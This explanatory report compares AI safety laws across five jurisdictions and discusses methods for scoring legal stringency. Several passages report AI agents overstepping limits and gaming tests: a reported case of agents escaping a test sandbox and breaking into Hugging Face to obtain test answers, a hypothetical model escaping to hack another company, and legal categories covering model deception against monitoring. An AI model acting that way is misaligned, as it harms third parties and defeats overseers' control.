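# Comparing the strictness of AI safety laws across jurisdictions

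## What does it mean to call one AI law stricter than another?

Governments make AI safety laws to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, and in 2025 California enacted a law on the most capable models. Much of this law deals with everyday matters such as hiring software. A smaller part concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparably large harm that is hard to reverse, from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. That part applies mostly to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on.

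*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the very strongest models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. A chart that only ticked off the areas each jurisdiction covers would make them look far more similar than they are. A better comparison requires deciding what "strict" means.

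### Demands, reach and consequences

Researchers who compare laws call strictness *stringency*. It covers how much a rule requires of those it binds, how many it binds, and what happens if they do not comply.

Two invented laws can serve as an example. Country A requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to pay an outside laboratory to test it for dangerous capabilities, and to wait for the results before release. The law covers four companies, and the maximum fine is $20,000. Country B requires every company that offers an AI product to file a one-page description with a ministry. This law covers nine thousand companies. A company that fails to file can be fined 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, and the ministry can take its product off the market.

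A has stricter requirements, while B applies more widely and has heavier penalties. The two texts alone don't establish which is stricter overall. Someone worried about models that could help make a pathogen will care most about A's testing requirement, but if the test costs $2 million, a company that considers only money will skip it and pay the fine. A small business owner who isn't concerned about pathogens will find it harder to operate under B.

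Real AI laws can use similar terms but set very different penalties. South Korea's Act borrows the EU's vocabulary of "risk" and "transparency", according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from a think tank on European policy. The Korean Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while fines under the EU Act can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

### Binding law and soft law

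Binding law creates legal duties, while "soft law" usually refers to official measures that do not, such as guidance, national strategies and voluntary codes. The phrase "AI regulation" covers both, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) opens with the confusion this causes. The United Kingdom's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" contained no legally binding requirements and did not propose a bill, whereas the EU AI Act carries financial penalties. Citizens who mistake principles for statutes may believe they have legal protections that do not exist.

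*Comparing Apples to Oranges* proposes a taxonomy of eleven metrics. Some concern a law's standing, such as whether a legislature has adopted it and whether it is new or an older law put to new use. Others cover whom it reaches, how an authority enforces it, which sanctions are available, and whether it applies before or after harm occurs. The rest include the maturity of the surrounding digital law and how far lawmakers consulted outsiders. The taxonomy covers only binding instruments, and the paper applies it to the EU Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, a US executive order, a Canadian bill and a Brazilian bill. By the time the paper came out, only the EU and Chinese instruments were law, because President Trump had revoked the order, the Canadian bill had stalled, and Brazil's was still before its lower house. The taxonomy has a metric for adoption status, but these changes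 suggest that any comparison should record an instrument's legal force separately, with a date.

Political scientists have faced a similar problem with treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes an agreement's legal character along three dimensions, which are obligation (whether it legally binds the parties), precision (how unambiguously it defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it). These dimensions vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise but delegated almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but most of its commitments were too general to require much of the parties.

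Abbott and colleagues left stringency out of their definition of legalization because a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. They also left out compliance, because a definition that included it could not be used to study whether legalization makes states comply. Similarly, a stringency score for AI laws that includes actual compliance cannot be used to test whether stringent laws produce compliance.

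For AI, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) similarly records legal force separately from content. The paper notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. The distinction between voluntary and binding rules is sometimes unclear. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but its purpose is to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

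### Law on paper and law in practice

A statute can be binding and demanding, with heavy penalties, and still change nothing if nobody applies it. Law on paper is what the text requires, while law in practice is what authorities apply and enforce and what people obey.

The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026), which is not about AI, gives some idea of how much legal texts, supporting institutions and perceived enforcement can differ. It scores the three separately across 190 economies. The global figure is 67 percent for women's legal rights, 53 percent for perceived enforcement, and 47 percent for the policies and institutions that make the laws work. These are different scales, so subtracting one figure from another doesn't give an exact gap, but the legal rights figure alone would give too favorable a picture.

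A comparison of penalties needs the same distinction. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) separate the sanctions a law allows from the institutions and resources available to find violations and act on them. They thought the fines in the draft EU Act were heavy but were unsure about the resources for enforcement.

There is little evidence about how AI laws work in practice, especially on catastrophic risk. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026) surveyed laws and enforcement in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* and found that enforcement typically concerns data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deceptive practices. Existing indices mostly cover what laws and policies say on paper. For example, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) does not directly assess whether the measures it records achieve their aims.

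### Three ways to measure stringency

One can compare the strictness of AI laws by scoring the requirements in their texts, estimating what compliance costs, or inferring strictness from what happens after the laws take effect.

Scoring the text is the natural choice for new laws, because the text is available before there is any record of compliance. The score measures only the law as written.

Cost is a closer measure of the burden a law puts on a company. Siegmann and Anderljung separate the cost of complying with a requirement from the cost of proving compliance, and for AI the proof may well cost more. But cost depends on the company as much as on the law. A developer that already pays for outside testing will report that country A's law costs it almost nothing, which makes the law look lax.

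The public cares about outcomes, but outcomes have many causes besides law. Catastrophic outcomes also reveal little about the law, because almost every country will have avoided a catastrophe so far, and a country with no rules would get the same score as one with excellent rules. An outcome measure for catastrophic risk would have to use something more immediate, such as the share of powerful models that outsiders tested before release.

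In studies of environmental policy, the three approaches often give different answers. Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini (2020), in *Measuring environmental policy stringency*, ranked up to 19 mostly rich countries by several indicators over the years 1995 to 2009 and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking by what firms spent on pollution control matched ranking by an index of policies at 0.35. A measure based on carbon emissions matched the policy index at 0.28 and spending at 0.21. With so few countries, correlations this small are hard to distinguish from zero. Botta and Koźluk, who built the policy index, had reported "relatively high" correlations with other measures in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, so the result depends on which measures are compared. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted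 Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, even found that US states with higher compliance costs tended to get *lower* marks for effort from environmental organisations.

This is a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a measure captures what it is named after. These indicators were all called measures of stringency, but they cannot all have measured the same thing.

*Inter-coder reliability* is how consistently coders, working independently, assign the same values to the same legal text under written rules, after correcting for agreement expected by chance. A measure can be reliable without capturing strictness, and can aim at strictness without being reliable. For example, two coders who count the word "shall" in a statute will agree almost perfectly, but they will have measured drafting style. Two lawyers who each rate a statute's strictness from one to ten are at least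 trying to measure strictness, but one may give it a four and the other an eight.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* calls consistent rating "a complex task". Its raters aligned their interpretations and refined the criteria as they went. This is sensible and produces one agreed answer, but only a separate test can show how often two people working independently would have reached that answer.

### Who needs the comparison

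**Do strict laws drive firms away?** Economists have long asked whether strict environmental rules drive polluters abroad, an idea known as the pollution haven hypothesis. *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* (Brunel and Levinson, 2016) notes that questions about investment, jobs and trade cannot be answered empirically without some measure of stringency. A similar claim already features in political debate about AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports and criticises OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight.

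Testing this requires a measure of the cost a firm would avoid by moving. A high strictness score for a law's text can be badly misleading here, because the law may still apply to a firm that moves abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital of the EU AI Act saying that the rules should also cover providers abroad when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. A company that moves from Paris to London but keeps selling in France would therefore avoid very little of the cost.

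Researchers can sometimes do without a strictness score. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies sales of crypto tokens around July 2017, when the US securities regulator signalled tougher enforcement and Europe had no comparable change. A change in one jurisdiction at a known date takes the place of an index. The study's design carries over to AI better than its results would, because a company with data centres cannot move as cheaply as a token issuer could.

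**Do strict rules spread?** The "Brussels Effect" is the tendency of EU rules to become a standard elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products outside the EU because one version is cheaper than two, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. EU law can have a de facto effect without being the strictest on every dimension, as long as it requires something that other laws do not. A single overall score would hide that difference, so studying this effect calls for a separate score for each dimension and an estimate of what it costs to maintain two versions of a product.

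The evidence that the AI Act is having such an effect differs across company governance, privacy policies and legislation. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports an analysis of 2,973 companies in which 47 percent of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That 47 percent is only about a hundred firms, because 13 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework and 53 percent of those cited the Act. Hajdari describes these firms as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the same article explains that it binds foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU, so some of them may simply be obeying the law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the Act in the privacy documents of language-model providers, with one company, the French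 developer Mistral, referring to it explicitly. CEPA found few governments copying the Act in their own legislation.

These findings are compatible because they concern different channels. The current disagreement is about how easily a company can comply in one market and not in another, and Schwab and colleagues summarise two sides. One side holds that a company can usually keep the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so it costs little to give Europe full documentation and other markets the minimum. It makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself and could shape practice if the EU specifies them early enough. The other side holds that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice already apply to the model throughout, and that the cost of customising models for each market makes the Code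 a global baseline for the companies that sign it. On either view, a coder should record whether each duty applies to the model or to its documents, because two laws with the same number of duties could have quite different effects abroad.

**Do states keep their commitments?** Governments have signed declarations on AI safety at a series of summits, and someone may want to know whether domestic law followed. That requires comparing the declarations with the statutes, and the statutes with how officials apply them. Abbott and colleagues insist on separating legal force, content and compliance. Recording these in separate columns lets a researcher check whether states honour binding promises more often than voluntary ones.

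Negotiators who want a treaty to align existing rules need a record of each law's individual provisions, including a note wherever a search found none. A strictness ranking is of little use to them because two countries can earn the same total without a single duty in common. Schwab and colleagues built their dataset partly to help with such negotiations. Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction in their sample that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, so on that point negotiators would have almost nothing to align and would be writing the rule from scratch.

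## How can AI laws with similar headings impose different duties?

A company that develops one of the most capable AI models may have to follow rules in the European Union, California, New York, South Korea and China. All five sets of rules cover risk assessment and, in some way, incidents. Many of their differences are in definitions and cross-references.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires every provider to document its models. Providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have further safety duties. The Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. METR's *frontier ai regulations*, a guide from a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter.

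California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, copies much of SB 53 word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, and an enforcement decree sets the thresholds that the Act leaves open. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date from August 2023 and mainly concern what those services show the public.

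### The five regimes side by side

The table covers the duties closest to catastrophic risk. "Operations" are the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties only for "large" ones | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | AI businesses whose systems meet the decree's criteria | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
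| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk; no revenue test | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | At least 10^26 operations, plus criteria on technology and risk; no revenue test for the safety duty | Offering a public service, with more duties if it could sway opinion or mobilise people; no compute or revenue test |
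| Main safety duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report at release, report critical safety incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a system to monitor and respond to incidents | Security assessment and algorithm filing; stop and correct illegal content |
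| Deadlines | Notify within 2 weeks of reaching the threshold; report incidents "without undue delay" (Act) or in 2 to 15 days (Code) | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk to life | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk to life | No separate deadline in the Act for reporting an incident | Report illegal content "promptly"; file the algorithm within 10 working days of launch |
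| Who receives the result | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only | 30 million won | No fine in the Measures; suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

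Four of the regimes use training compute to identify powerful models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the other three use 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have safety duties in Europe but none based on compute in California, New York or South Korea. The thresholds also have different legal effects. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has the capabilities in question, but the provider can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less compute. In California, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, and the count includes later fine-tuning. The Korean duty applies only if a system exceeds 10^26 operations, uses the most advanced technology and poses risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In China, even a small chatbot can have duties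 as soon as the public can use it.

California's revenue test leaves smaller frontier developers with duties but no fine for breaking them. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about the model at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes only a *large* frontier developer liable for the civil penalty. If the start-up hid an incident, it would break the law, but the Act would provide no fine. New York's law has the same gap. A dataset that records "binds all frontier developers" in one column and "$1 million" in another would wrongly suggest that the penalty applies to all of them.

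The penalties in the table differ by several orders of magnitude. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU ceiling for general-purpose models is $600 million. (The AI Act's better-known 7 percent ceiling is for prohibited uses of AI.) California would need to prove 600 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to reach the same sum. The Korean fine applies to a company that ignores a ministerial order to correct a violation, fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or fails to appoint a required domestic representative. Failing to assess risk does not directly trigger it. China's Measures refer to other statutes for fines, and the one on personal information allows up to 5 percent of annual turnover for serious violations. The power to suspend a service may matter more to a large company than the smaller fines.

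Short summaries can also omit who controls a deadline. A table by METR (2026) lists "internal use reports every three months" among SB 53's obligations. These reports summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house. Three months is the default, but the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets a quarterly default, but allows a different schedule only if the regulator agrees to it.

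### What counts as evaluation

A coder who interprets "evaluation" loosely could record five laws as requiring it, even though the requirements include things as different as a company's published plan, a test against somebody else's standard, and an examination by an outsider.

California mostly requires a plan. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including the capabilities it would treat as dangerous and its use of outside evaluators. The law does not specify a test or a pass mark. A company could cover the topic of outside evaluators by writing that it consults them when it judges this useful. When it releases a model, it must report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

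Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the law, because a developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more exact. It accepts that companies are legally accountable for their own commitments but points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

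This design makes the strictness of SB 53 vary from company to company. Suppose one developer promises to have two outside laboratories test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, and another promises only to "consider" such tests. If neither commissions a test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a detailed framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one. The first developer can also weaken its promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days.

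New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, which leaves less room for vagueness. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the third-party audits that appeared in earlier drafts.

The EU Act holds companies to an external standard. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. "State of the art" is imprecise, but the company cannot substitute its own policy for it. The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. Signatories still decide how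 much risk is acceptable, so they set part of the standard they must meet.

China comes closest to setting a numerical pass mark. A national standard for generative AI services calls for testing with at least 1,000 questions sampled from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Officials review the results when a provider registers a service. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as registration combined with administrative control. On a scale that measured only fixed standards and official review, China would probably score higher than the EU. But the test questions mostly concern political content, discrimination and the rights of individuals and businesses, so a model that passes easily could still help someone make a nerve agent.

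South Korea's law requires the developer to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle and to send the results to the ministry. An official therefore sees the results, which publishing them on a website wouldn't guarantee. The law doesn't require an independent laboratory to repeat the tests.

California has since started to regulate auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which its governor signed on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from then on. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls needed for compliance with state law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so these rules on who may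 check a developer do not by themselves oblige a frontier developer to be checked. Giving California a point for mandatory outside evaluation because the laws' titles mention audits would therefore be a coding error.

A codebook could separate these duties by recording who designs the test, who performs it, who sets the pass mark and what happens after a failure. California would differ sharply from the EU, South Korea and China on the last item. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly on a test unless the developer's own framework does, while the EU, Korean and Chinese authorities can order a company to stop or restrict what it offers.

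### What counts as an incident

The EU Act defines a serious incident by its result, which an AI system may cause directly or indirectly. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

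- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
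- deception by a model against its developer, to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't count if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

Under this list, the theft of a frontier model's complete weights is not in itself reportable in California if nobody is hurt. A signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind. The Californian duty does apply if a developer loses control of a model and one person sprains a wrist, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity.

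SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in its whistleblower provisions. That definition includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, and it covers foundation models, a wider class that includes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control of a "foundation model" as a critical safety incident, which matches the whistleblower definition. The reporting definition covers only frontier models, though developers may report incidents involving lesser models. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and a coder who searches for the defined term could make the same mistake.

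New York now uses California's narrower definition of a safety incident. Its earlier definition tied such incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a developer there can't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish. The New York State Senate's announcement of the act, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test as improvements on California. They make reports faster but don't make more kinds of event reportable, since both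 laws define an incident the same way.

Both states require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. But the rule covers only critical safety incidents, so a dangerous event outside the four categories does not trigger it, however urgent it is.

Researchers disagree about whether China has an AI incident-reporting duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists one. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, providers that find illegal content or misuse of their service must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction other than the EU and California mandated AI-specific incident reporting. The two sources disagree because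 they count different things as incidents. Article 14 does require reporting, but a chatbot's banned political answer would trigger it, so treating it as equivalent to California's duty would mislead someone interested in loss of control or weapons.

### Near misses, small harms and irreversible harm

Gomez and colleagues examined SB 53, the EU Act and the Code to determine when an AI incident should lead to an international response. They drew up eight criteria and tested them on ten documented incidents. Their procedure marked five for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three. They also varied the facts of each incident, such as how many countries it affected, to see when the result would change. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the incidents differently. Their comparison of the legal texts doesn't depend on those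 judgements and is more useful for measuring strictness.

Their main criticism is that both jurisdictions usually wait for confirmed harm. This works better for car accidents than for model theft, because a developer can see that somebody has taken the weights but may never learn what the thief did with them. The people who could confirm an injury, such as doctors or police in another country, may not know that a stolen model was involved. By the time anyone connects the injury to the theft, the harm may have spread widely.

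A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. SB 53 imposes no general duty to report near misses. Gomez and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe near-miss obligations as absent, because the law's deception category requires no injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that this clause can determine whether an event without harm is reportable. The exception is narrow and subject to several conditions.

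The EU Code asks signatories to include near-miss information in their reports about serious incidents. The AI Office might receive it in an update, sent every four weeks until the incident is resolved, or in a final report up to 60 days after that. Gomez and colleagues point out that the information could arrive sooner through an update to the company's safety framework or model report. The company makes those updates only if it thinks the change is important, and it has a commercial reason to think otherwise.

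The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which Gomez and colleagues use as a comparison, has a broader test than the AI Act. It counts an incident as significant if it has caused *or could cause* severe disruption or financial loss, and a company in a covered sector must give an early warning within 24 hours. EU law therefore already has wording that covers harm that has not happened yet, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of countries' arrangements, usefully records a legal duty to report incidents and explicit coverage of near misses as separate items.

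Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a rule for adding up small incidents that can together amount to a large one. Neither law sets a period over which to count related events, a number that triggers a report, or a way to combine reports from different developers. In one test case, thousands of uncoordinated users made sexualised images of people without their consent using the Grok image generator, producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Assessing each image separately would not capture the scale of this. California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, which makes patterns hard to find.

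For catastrophic risk, I would put less weight on the Grok example than on a series of small computer intrusions.

SB 53 would not cover non-consensual images even if it had a rule for adding incidents together. Twenty small break-ins by the same model might indicate a much larger danger, but the statute's definition of catastrophic risk requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

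Irreversibility has a similarly limited role. The EU definition requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, but irreversibility doesn't make any other kind of harm more urgent to report. SB 53 doesn't use it at all, so a developer need not report a small incident early just because its consequences can't be undone. Schwab and colleagues found the same three gaps in the jurisdictions they mapped, which don't include the United States.

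### One incident under five laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a new model using 3 × 10^26 operations and has not released it. The company is based in California, has an office in New York where staff also use the new model, and sells an older model in Europe, South Korea and China. In December 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, the new model escapes its sealed test environment, breaks into another company's computer and copies some files. Nobody is injured, and the clean-up costs $40,000.

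*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a very similar incident in July 2026. Agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute separately recorded nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by agents across ten evaluation runs.

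**California.** Three of the four categories do not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was tiny. That leaves deception, whose conditions are all open to argument. Arnold and Llerena ask whether a model that uses every available route to finish its task is deceiving its developer, especially if it made no attempt to hide what it did. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was meant to bring out hacking skills but probably not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, since a $40,000 break-in falls far short of 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face case was arguably not reportable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) treats the case as outside the law and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator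 behind SB 53, considers this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it.

If the duty does apply, the invented company has 15 days to report. The report needs to include little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The event might also appear in the company's next summary of risks from internal use. If the company has promised in its own framework to tell the authorities about any escape from a test environment, breaking that promise would violate SB 53 whether or not the escape was a critical safety incident.

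**New York.** The RAISE Act requires nothing in December 2026. If the same event happened a month later, the company would face the same dispute over the definition, but would have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. New York's regulator will have power to make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to narrow the gap without a new statute.

In the European Union, the first dispute is whether the Act applies. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which favours the company. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue about whether an internal test counts as real-world testing once the model reaches a stranger's computer. If the Act does apply, somebody must still decide whether the break-in seriously harmed property or breached rules that protect fundamental rights. Gomez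 and colleagues criticise the fundamental-rights wording in particular as hard to test under time pressure.

The Code is clearer for companies that signed it. Its reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, if they have reason to suspect that their model was involved. The company could still argue that this breach wasn't serious enough, or that a voluntary code can't extend the Act to an unreleased model. A company that never signed would have a stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

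In South Korea, the company must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents if its model meets the decree's extra criteria. It's unclear how far this duty covers a model the company has not yet supplied to anyone. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, but the Act sets no separate deadline for reporting this break-in, so the ministry might learn of it only from the risk-management results the company submits.

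China's Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They probably require no report here, because the company's new model isn't on offer and, although its older model is covered, Article 14 deals with illegal content and misuse by users. China's separate cybersecurity rules might require one, particularly if the computer was in China, and the duty could fall on the computer's owner. The same is true of NIS2 in Europe. A search limited to AI laws would miss these reports, though they might be how a government first finds out.

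Small changes to the facts can change the result considerably. If the model deleted its logs to hide the escape, the argument for deception under California's law would be much stronger, although the company could still dispute that catastrophic risk had increased. If the break-in disabled a hospital's equipment and one patient was hurt, California would probably require a report because loss of control had caused an injury. If the model instead entered a thousand computers and hurt nobody, the company could make nearly the same argument against reporting as it could if the model had entered only one.

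## How have researchers turned legal rules into numbers, and what went wrong?

Scholars of company law were scoring statutes well before any country had an AI act. In their method, called *leximetrics*, a coder reads a legal text, compares it with a fixed written definition and records a value such as 0 or 1. Siems and Deakin (2010), in *Comparative Law and Finance*, use the word more broadly, for any quantitative measurement of law. The best-known index built from such coding appeared in 1998. More than a hundred published papers relied on it, but its scores turned out to be wrong for most of the countries it covered.

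### Six rules in 49 countries

Four economists, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, wanted to know whether law affects how companies raise money. They reasoned that people will buy shares more readily if the law stops managers and controlling owners from taking the company's assets for themselves. To test this in *Law and Finance* (1998), they scored how well each country protects shareholders. They chose six rules, gave a country one point for each one it had, and called the total the antidirector rights index.

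| Rule | A country scores 1 if its company law or commercial code... |
|---|---|
| Proxy by mail | lets shareholders post their proxy vote to the company |
| Shares not blocked | does not let companies make shareholders deposit their shares before a general meeting, which would stop them selling for some days |
| Cumulative voting | lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate for the board, or lets minorities name a proportional number of directors |
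| Oppressed minorities | lets holders of 10 percent or less challenge decisions in court, or make the company buy their shares if they object to a fundamental change such as a merger |
| Pre-emptive rights | gives existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, unless shareholders vote to waive it |
| Calling a meeting | lets holders of 10 percent of the capital, or of some smaller share, call an extraordinary meeting |

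The six points have equal weight, so the total runs from 0 to 6, and there are twenty different ways to score 3.

La Porta and colleagues then compared families of legal systems. Common-law systems descend from English law and traditionally give judges a large part in making rules, while civil-law systems rely more on codes and have French, German and Scandinavian branches. Common-law countries averaged scores of 4.00 and civil-law countries 2.42. The economists concluded that common law protects investors better. They also found that countries with higher scores had larger stock markets and companies with more widely spread ownership.

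According to Siems and Deakin, the European Commission cited this research to justify a directive on shareholders' rights, and the World Bank used this line of work to press developing countries to change their laws.

### Spamann's recoding

Spamann (2010), in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, collected the legal data again for 46 of the 49 countries, leaving out Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe for lack of a suitable local lawyer. An earlier version, *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), describes the procedure. Lawyers in each country answered a questionnaire and often several rounds of follow-up questions. Spamann checked their answers against statutes, cases and legal commentaries, then scored every country under the same fifteen-page coding protocol. A 197-page appendix gives the legal source for each score. The 1998 article had only the six short definitions and named its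 source as "company law or commercial code". It drew mostly on secondary sources, such as an accounting firm's country guides, without involving lawyers.

Spamann kept the 1998 definitions and, where one was ambiguous, tried every plausible reading. The main results use the readings that seemed most sensible, which also happened to fit the original scores best. Even so, 33 of the 46 countries needed a new score, including 25 of the 30 civil-law countries. The correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.53, so the original scores account for only about 28 percent of the variation in the corrected ones. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

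| Average score | Original index (1998) | Spamann's correction | Economists' revision (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| All civil law | 2.42 | 3.63 | 3.11 |
| French | 2.33 | 3.40 | 2.90 |
| German | 2.33 | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Scandinavian | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 |

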